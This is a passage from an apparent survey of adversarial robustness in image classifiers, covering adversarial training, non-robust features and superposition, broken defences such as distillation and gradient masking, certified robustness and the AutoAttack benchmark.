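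A more serious concern was that PGD might miss the worst perturbations. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, all with almost the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much worse perturbations, but accepted that isolated ones might exist.

### Robust accuracy and network size

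On MNIST, the adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly. At a budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 93.2% after one 40-step PGD run and 89.3% after 100-step runs from 20 starting points. The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for a standard network and for one with layers ten times as wide.

| Network and training | Clean images | Gradient sign attack | PGD, 20 steps |
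|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard width, gradient sign | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard width, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, gradient sign | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The best robust accuracy was 45.8%, which later networks have far exceeded. Training on single-step gradient sign examples gave no protection against PGD. The networks became more accurate on images attacked with the single-step method than on clean ones, because they had learned to recognise the narrow set of perturbations it produces.

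Mądry and colleagues concluded that robustness requires more capacity, meaning a larger network. A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one because it has to separate the boxes of permitted perturbations around the training images, not just the images themselves. On MNIST, they began with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label.

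On CIFAR-10, widening the network tenfold raised clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points under PGD training, but robust accuracy by only 2.1. Without adversarial training, the wide network scored only 3.5% against PGD, so size alone provided almost no robustness at this perturbation budget.

Some of the MNIST network's robustness came from thresholding its input, which suits images of digits. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter sets every pixel darker than some threshold to zero, so changing a dark pixel has no effect unless the pixel crosses the threshold. This loses little information in MNIST, where pixels are mostly black or white, but it would lose more in photographs, which depend on intermediate shades. Thresholding was not sufficient by itself. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into networks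 by hand, PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

### A toy model of strong and weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used an artificial problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to show that adversarial training also changes what a classifier relies on. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.02.

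A single weak feature is nearly useless because its sign matches the label only 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 still has a mean of 0.02y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 97.7% of the time.

An attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.04 against the label, which is a twenty-fifth of the feature's standard deviation. The weak features' average then has a mean of −0.02y, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and an attacker must shift that feature by more than 1, over 25 times as much, to change its answer.

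Ordinary training favours the weak features because they give higher accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier and slightly larger η, ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy on clean inputs and under 1% on attacked ones. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and accuracy is 95% on both clean and attacked inputs.

They also proved that no classifier for this problem can be both very accurate and robust. If its error rate on clean inputs is e, its accuracy under shifts of 2η is at most 19e, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The limit arises because an input whose strong feature is +1 while its weak features lean toward −1 can occur in two ways that a classifier cannot tell apart. Without an attack, it occurs when the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which is true of 5% of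 inputs with that label. Under attack, it occurs when the label is +1 and the strong feature is right, which is true of 95% of inputs with that label. A classifier that answers −1 is right in the first case but wrong in the second, which is 19 times as common.

More training data would not remove this conflict, because the conflict is part of the classification problem itself. Photographs may be different, since people recognise them accurately despite small perturbations, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust seems possible. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore brittle features that predict the label. They also say that ordinary training may not find an accurate and robust classifier even where one exists.

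### Why successful perturbations grow and gain recognisable content

Adversarial training removes weight from features that an attacker can reverse within the budget. Tsipras and colleagues saw this in linear classifiers that separate handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel whose correlation was below a threshold set by the budget. To fool the robust classifier, an attacker has to change the remaining features, each of which takes a larger change to reverse.

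The direction of the best perturbation changes too. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, analyzed this for two normally distributed classes with opposite means, μ and −μ. If the directions vary independently, the best ordinary classifier gives each one a weight of μ/s, where μ is the mean in that direction and s is the variance. Suppose direction A has mean 1 and variance 1, and direction B has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The weights are then 1 and 10. The best L2 perturbation points along the weights, so nearly all of it lies in direction B, where the class means hardly differ.

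Adversarial training has the same effect as replacing each variance s with a larger one:

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

The number λ depends on the budget, and larger budgets bring the variances closer together. With λ = 1, the variances become 2.62 and 1.11, and the weights 0.38 and 0.09. Most of the perturbation now lies in direction A, where the class means differ most. In an image, this perturbation would look like a step from one class toward the other.

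Images from adversarially trained networks fit this account. Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with L2 budgets of 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on a reduced version of ImageNet. These budgets are 15 and 40 times the ones used in training and allow an average change of roughly 20 to 26 levels per value. Attacks on ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original image, while attacks on robust networks often produced what looked like an image of another class. The budgets were the same for every network, so these images show what a perturbation looks like but not the smallest size that works.

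Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust MNIST network with an L2 budget of 4, about three times the average size the Carlini–Wagner attack had needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network. That budget is enough to turn 16 white pixels black, which can erase a short stroke. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a 9 that lost part of its loop and became a 7 or a 4, and an 8 that lost part of its left side and became a 3. Some of the images also contained speckle with no evident meaning. Mądry and colleagues judged that the changes would mislead people too, but they did not test this, and controlled experiments on the question came only in the 2020s.

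### Non-robust features in real images

The toy model assumes that weak but useful features exist, and Ilyas and colleagues looked for them in photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker perturbs every image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label.

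Their first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image x, they took a different image at random and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the altered image x's label. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with activations from an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the original test images.

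| Training images and method | Clean | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training therefore produced some robustness when the images were restricted to features that a robust network uses, but adversarial training gave more than three times the accuracy at a budget of 0.5.

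In the second experiment, the perturbations contained the useful information. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 image, by at most 0.5 in L2 norm, until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, a new network trained on this set classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

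In the random version, the perturbation might slightly strengthen visible features of the new label, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that this could account for a small amount of the accuracy. The second version rules out this explanation by always replacing a label with the next one in the list. Visible content then reliably predicts the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would fail on normal test images. The new network still got 43.7% of them right, so it must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in natural images.

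Non-robust features could also explain transfer, because networks trained on similar data would learn many of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Adversarial examples that are plain errors

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that some adversarial examples come from errors in a particular classifier and use no feature of the data. He constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. When he used them in the relabelling experiment, the new network did not learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but they claim that non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable, even if other causes contribute.

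The comment *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raised the possibility that the second network simply copies the first, because the relabelled images record the first network's answers. The failure of Nakkiran's perturbations helps to answer this objection, because they should have worked if any set of the first network's answers were enough. Ilyas and colleagues add that the experiment succeeds when the two networks have different designs, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights.

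The two explanations therefore apply to different adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds, using the term "adversarial bugs" for blind spots specific to one set of weights. Adversarial training can work against both, since it lowers the loss on any perturbation PGD finds, whatever its cause.

### Features that share directions in a network

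More recent work traces some of the vulnerability to how networks store features. A layer can represent a feature, such as furriness, as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with n activations has room for only n perpendicular directions, but it can represent more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference does little harm on normal images, where few features are active at once.

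An attacker can make the interference from many features add up. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the target's reading, but raising all 100 by that amount adds 1.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making each feature active less often increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack, although they became temporarily more robust when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the ordinary network had about twice the interference of the robust one.

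For ResNet18, a widely used ImageNet classifier, Gorton and Lewis's evidence is indirect, because they could not change the network's superposition directly and observe the effect on robustness. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's activations from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD images activated an average of 351 autoencoder features, compared with 126 for clean images.

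In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small linear networks to compress the evidence for many classes into fewer dimensions, and predicted the perturbations that would fool them. The L2 perturbation that best turns class j into class k is proportional to Wᵀ(w_k − w_j), where W holds the compressing weights and w_j and w_k are the directions of the two classes. PGD found perturbations in nearly the same directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one.

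Results from the same networks may explain why attacks transfer. Networks trained from different starting weights on uncorrelated inputs arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. The share rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

The prediction was weaker for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues compressed the final representation of CIFAR-10 vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. They used the class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. With two dimensions for the ten classes, predictions and measurements correlated at 0.89, but accuracy on unperturbed images was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was 0.16. Strong weight decay, a common penalty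 on large weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 without forced compression. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

This work adds a mechanism missing from the account based on non-robust features. It implies that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which directions overlap with it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it could also explain the drawbacks of robustness, because a network can store fewer features when they overlap less. Neither study estimates how much of the increase in perturbation size comes from reduced superposition.

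### The costs of adversarial training

The most visible drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on clean images. Tsipras and colleagues measured this drop on CIFAR-10 by training and testing networks at several L-infinity limits on perturbation size.

| Budget in training and testing | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
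| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Mixing clean and attacked images in equal parts at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%. The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of data. With very few training images, especially on MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, and it lowered clean accuracy only as the training set grew. Later networks have reduced this loss.

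*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports a related pattern among 18 ImageNet networks. The more accurate networks were generally less robust. The study compared different network designs, so it does not measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy.

Adversarial training also takes much more computation. With seven PGD steps, each update needs seven gradient calculations for the attack and one for the weights, or about eight times the computation of ordinary training. With the 40 steps used for MNIST, the factor is about 41. Robust training also needs larger networks, which adds further computation, and it may need more data. Ilyas and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Schmidt and colleagues in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples proportional to √d, where d is the number of input values.

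Adversarial training can protect poorly against attacks that differ from those used in training. The networks trained on gradient sign examples had zero accuracy against PGD at the same budget. It can also protect poorly against larger budgets. The MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3.

Changing the norm can reverse which classifier is more robust. In the toy model, the classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands an L-infinity change 25 times as large as the one that defeats the averaging classifier. But adversarial training has made this classifier easier to fool when perturbations are measured in L2. An L2 perturbation of size 1 brings the strong feature to zero, while bringing the average of the weak features to zero typically takes a shift of 0.02 in each, which has an L2 size of 0.02 × √10,000 = 2.

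Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained only against L-infinity attacks, also appeared to resist L2 attacks, with good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. That result may overstate its robustness. The network's thresholds make the gradient zero at dark pixels, so PGD has no gradient to follow even where brightening one past the threshold would help the attack. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that networks trained this way remain vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients.

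## 2017 to 2020: why most reported robustness gains failed

As adversarial training developed, researchers proposed many other defences, most of which seemed to make networks much harder to fool. When other researchers attacked these defences with better methods, small perturbations usually still worked. Much of the apparent increase in the perturbation size needed to fool a network had come from testing with attacks too weak to find the smaller perturbations that worked.

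### What a failed attack proves

An attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that fools a network, because another attack may find a smaller one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that a defender must therefore show that no attack works, even though an attacker needs only one that does.

A defence can therefore raise the measured perturbation size without changing the true minimum. If two networks each have a smallest successful perturbation of 0.2, but the smallest the attack finds is 0.25 on the first and 1.0 on the second, the second looks four times as robust. For the same reason, a simple attack's success rate understates what attackers can do, as Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) say of their own results in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*.

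Testing with random changes does not show that a system can withstand an attacker, who searches for failures deliberately. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a second network on the probabilities produced by a first one. During training, they divided both networks' raw scores by a large constant before converting them to probabilities. They removed the division at test time, which left the second network with very large scores and probabilities close to 0 or 1. On one network, the success rate of attacks fell from 95% to under 0.5%. Papernot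 and colleagues attributed such gains to gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰.

A two-label example shows how large scores can shrink a gradient this much. If the correct label's score leads by s, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that lead has magnitude 1/(1 + eˢ). For s = 7, this is about 0.0009. Multiplying both scores by ten makes the lead 70 and the gradient about 4 × 10⁻³¹. The boundary between the labels does not move, because the scores are still equal at the same images.

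Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method. In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) published *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They modified a standard attack by reducing the scores before they were converted to probabilities and making two other small changes. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels. Their later attacks, including the L2 attack described earlier, succeeded on every image, with or without distillation.

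### Ten detectors

Other defences tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors and evaded all of them. Some had seemed more effective than they were because they had been tested on weak attacks. One detector, which used activations from the network's inner layers, caught 99% of the examples made with simple attacks. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which was not designed to evade the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of normal images.

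To fool a classifier and a separate detector together, they combined the two into one function with an extra label for "adversarial". The extra label's score was (D + 1) × M, where M is the classifier's highest score and D is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags an image. When M is positive, the extra label has the highest score exactly when the detector flags the image. They could then run their usual minimum-norm attack on the combined function, with an ordinary label as the target.

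The table shows the average L2 size of the perturbation needed to produce a chosen wrong label, both without a detector and when the perturbation must also escape detection.

| Detector | MNIST, L2 size | CIFAR-10, increase in L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | – |
| Extra label for adversarial images | 2.26 | under 5% |
| Separate detector network | 2.31 | under 5% |
| Detector on the inner layers | – | 34% |
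| Comparison with training images | 3.81 | none |
| Random removal of units | 3.68 | about fivefold |

The detector based on training images checks whether an image's activations in the last hidden layer resemble those of training images with the same label. It worked fairly well on digits but failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical of their label than the original images did.

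The most effective defence on CIFAR-10 ran the network many times with different units switched off at random, and rejected an image if the answers varied too much. It was the only defence that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. Their first attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the examples. They then optimized each perturbation against many fixed versions of the network at once, and 98% of the perturbations succeeded. Their average L2 size on CIFAR-10 was 1.1, or about 5 brightness levels per value. Carlini and Wagner judged these changes imperceptible by eye, which may be too generous given the later test with bird photographs.

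One detector relied on a peculiarity of MNIST. It looked for unusual activity in pixel patterns that barely vary between normal images. On MNIST, these are mostly border pixels, which are almost always black in real digits but slightly brighter in typical adversarial examples. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, normal and adversarial images showed no such difference.

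### Gradient masking and its remedies

Distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients an attack needs, but small adversarial perturbations still exist. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three forms.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the defence changes its output in jumps or because the arithmetic is unstable. Stochastic gradients occur when a defence randomizes the image or the network, so the gradient differs each time it is calculated. Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the image through a long chain of steps, each of which multiplies the gradient. Halving the gradient at each of 100 steps shrinks it to about 10⁻³⁰ of its original size, and doubling it at each step enlarges it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

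Rounding every pixel value to the nearest tenth is a simple defence that shatters gradients. Suppose an image has 1,000 values, and a linear classifier multiplies each by a weight of +1 or −1, adds the results and a constant, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. The image scores 20, and the attacker may change each value by up to 0.03, or about 8/255. Without rounding, the attacker can lower every value with a weight of +1 by 0.03 and raise every value with a weight of −1 by the same amount. This lowers the score by 30, to −10, and the classifier no longer answers "cat".

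Rounding turns both 0.57 and 0.571 into 0.6. Because tiny changes don't affect the score, the gradient is zero at every pixel. PGD then has no direction to step in, so it stalls, and the image counts as robust.

The same perturbation still works despite the rounding. Lowering 0.57 by 0.03 gives 0.54, which rounds to 0.5 instead of 0.6, so the classifier receives a change of 0.1. If the values are spread evenly between the rounding thresholds, 30% of them are close enough to cross one. Those 300 values change by 0.1 each, and the score again falls by 30, to −10.

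To find this perturbation, the attacker computes the score with the rounding in place but computes the gradient as if rounding left each value unchanged. The gradient at each pixel is then that pixel's weight, +1 or −1, and PGD moves in the right direction. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works for any step that has a smooth approximation, although it often needs more iterations because the gradients are inexact. When they also used the approximation to compute the network's output, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

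An attacker can handle a randomized defence by averaging the gradients from many random draws before each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). This average estimates the gradient of the average loss, the quantity the attacker wants to raise. Averaging 100 independent draws reduces the random error by a factor of ten.

BPDA can also bypass a long chain of calculations, or an attacker can search over different variables. For example, some defences use many rounds of optimization to replace an image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. An attacker can search over the generator's inputs instead of searching over images directly. The generator can already produce any image found this way, so an ideal version of the defence would leave it unchanged.

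### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table gives accuracy under attack where a comparable earlier figure exists, and includes the two defences that withstood the attacks.

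| Defence | Images and budget | First reported | Remeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 8/255 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet, L2 limit | over 60% | 0% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |
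| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 47% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This shatters the gradient in the same way as rounding. The image transformations included JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of brightness levels. Athalye and colleagues attacked both by treating them as the identity function when calculating the gradient.

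The random-resizing defence enlarges each image by a random amount and pads it at random. EOT, an attack over many random choices, reduced the network's accuracy to zero, even though an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs. The defence's designers had dismissed this kind of attack as "computationally impossible".

Defense-GAN, the partly defeated defence, projected MNIST digits onto the output of an image generator. Athalye and colleagues' attack on the defence as implemented succeeded on 45% of images. They also found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect projection would leave unchanged. The remaining 55% accuracy therefore came from imperfections in the projection, not from the principle behind the defence.

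The two defences that held both used adversarial training. The accuracy originally reported for cascade adversarial training was only 16%, compared with over 70% for PGD adversarial training at the same perturbation budget. Adding thermometer encoding to PGD adversarial training reduced accuracy under attack from 47% to 30%. Masked gradients weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist strong perturbations.

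### Thirteen defences from 2020

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defences tested with such attacks by their designers rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet when they re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, they found better attacks on every one. The next table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10.

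| Defence | Budget | First reported | Remeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 8/255 | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

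The original evaluation of the diverse ensemble, a group of networks trained to disagree about the wrong labels, stopped PGD too early, after ten steps. The ensemble did not obviously mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack without changing the network or the perturbation budget. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. They then added an attack that starts from a distant misclassified image and moves along the network's decision boundary toward the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeated runs reduced it to zero.

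The k-winners-take-all defence was designed to mask gradients. Each layer keeps its largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image can therefore switch units on or off and make the loss jump, and the gradient describes the loss only until the next jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image to find a direction that increased the loss over a larger area. As with thermometer encoding, combining the defence with adversarial training was far weaker than adversarial training alone.

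An attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong quantity. The defence with one detector per class picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers tested it with an attack that maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class scores 5 and a wrong class scores 2, raising both by 3 improves that objective but leaves the network's answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised the difference between the score of a chosen wrong class and that of its strongest competitor, and tried each wrong class in turn. This lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%.

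*The Odds are Odd* detected adversarial examples by their unusual reaction to added noise, but this relied on flaws in existing attacks. Minimum-norm attacks stop at the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the network's answer, while PGD continues until the network is abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that tried to match the scores of a normal image from another class and also required the result to withstand noise. It reduced the detection rate from the reported 71.4% to zero.

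Another defence compressed MNIST images to protect against changes to a limited number of pixels. It reportedly kept over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed, although earlier work had found that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. A standard attack that included the compression step had to change a median of only 14.8 pixels to fool the defended network, compared with about 15 for an undefended one.

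Mixup inference averages a network's predictions over blends of the input with other images. It kept 43.9% accuracy under attack, but the blending added almost nothing, because the adversarially trained network it used scored 42.5% on its own.

ME-Net deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image before classifying it. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 40 random deletions, the accuracy of the version trained without adversarial training fell from 35% to 15%. They then removed the deletion and reconstruction steps and attacked the classifier alone, but could not get its accuracy below 10% at a perturbation size of 8/255. Training on images processed this way had apparently made the classifier slightly robust, although a stronger attack might still defeat it.

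The defence with one detector per class also kept 37% accuracy. Doubling the PGD steps and using ten random starts lowered this by only about one percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues thought the true figure was unlikely to be much lower, because the defence was simple and had no obvious source of gradient masking. The defence still did worse than PGD adversarial training.

One group of researchers concluded that no fixed attack can test every defence, because someone can always build a weak defence that blocks that attack. AutoAttack, an automated set of attacks that later became standard, only partly succeeded on two defences that the group broke completely.

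### Warning signs and the 2019 checklist

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on perturbation size fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
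- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

In each case, a more powerful attacker seems to do no better than a weaker one, or an attack fails where success is certainly possible. A network with thermometer encoding and adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% when they transferred perturbations from another network. The defence based on error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. A correctly run attack would have left it no better than guessing among the ten classes, because that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The designers had cited the same accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking.

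Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist. They advise researchers to state what the attacker knows and may change, test the complete defence with adaptive attacks, and publish their code and trained networks. Researchers should plot accuracy against the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero, and check that doubling the number of attack steps does not raise the success rate. The checklist also recommends attacks that use no gradients, transfer attacks from a similar network, and, for randomized defences, a test with the randomness fixed. If an attack fails even with the randomness fixed, the attack is probably faulty.

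When a defense is tested with several attacks, an image should count as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails. Suppose two attacks each fool the network on half of the images, but on different halves. Accuracy under either attack alone is 50%, but an attacker who can try both fools the network on every image.

Failing one of these checks usually reveals a fault in the evaluation, but passing them rules out only some common mistakes and does not guarantee the measured robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues call the list neither necessary nor sufficient, and say that completely ineffective defences could probably satisfy every item. For example, randomness in a defence can defeat both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks, so comparing the two may show nothing suspicious even when both are failing.

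Researchers nevertheless began to treat the five signs as a conclusive test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case of gradient masking, and that defences which inject random noise often owe most of their apparent robustness to it.

### Certified robustness

Certification proves that no perturbation below some size changes the network's answer for a given image, which gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest successful perturbation. A successful attack gives an upper bound, so the true size lies between the two.

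Exact proofs are too slow for most networks. Randomized smoothing, the subject of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), avoids this difficulty by changing the classifier. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. If the network gives that answer with probability p, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 size below the following radius can change it:

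radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

The formula comes from the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that give an answer with probability p under the noise. Its boundary is flat and lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. Moving the image a distance r toward that boundary lowers the probability of the answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability reaches one half when r = σΦ⁻¹(p). For any other classifier with the same p, the image must move at least that far before the probability falls to one half.

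Nobody can measure p exactly, so the calculation uses a lower bound estimated from the noisy copies. If the network gives all 100,000 copies the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. The radius is then about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. A larger radius requires more copies or more noise, and more noise makes images harder to classify. With σ = 0.5, the noise already has a standard deviation of about 127 brightness levels.

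A radius of 1.16 is nearly seven times 0.17, the average L2 size of the perturbations with which the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but it is far smaller than many commonly used perturbations. If a perturbation changes every value equally, an L2 size of 1.16 allows a change of 5.3 levels per value on a 32×32 image but only 0.8 on a 224×224 image. Covering every perturbation of up to 8/255 per value on the larger image would require a radius of 12.2. With p = 0.99, that radius requires noise with a standard deviation more than five times the whole brightness range, which would make the picture unrecognizable.

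Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that certification had reached ImageNet, but only for small perturbations. The best uncertified defences often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater. Such a gap may exist partly because attacks have not found some perturbations that fool the network, and partly because the proofs are too conservative to establish all of its robustness. A certificate also applies only to the image it was computed for, so certifying a test set does not prove that the network is robust on new images.

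## 2020 to 2026: standard attacks, leaderboards and robustness curves

Tramèr and colleagues had to design a separate attack for almost every defence they broke, which takes time and expertise. Researchers also needed a fixed test that would catch common failures automatically. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced such a test, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and has almost no settings to adjust. AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard on which the best CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 rose from 59.53% in 2019 to 73.71% in 2024.

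### How AutoAttack works

PGD often fails because the tester picks a poor step size. Steps that are too large jump over useful perturbations, and steps that are too small leave the attack stuck near its starting point. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) replaces the fixed step size with a rule that adjusts it during the attack. With a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, APGD starts with a step size of 16/255, twice the budget, and checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change then. After halving, it restarts from the image with the highest loss so far.

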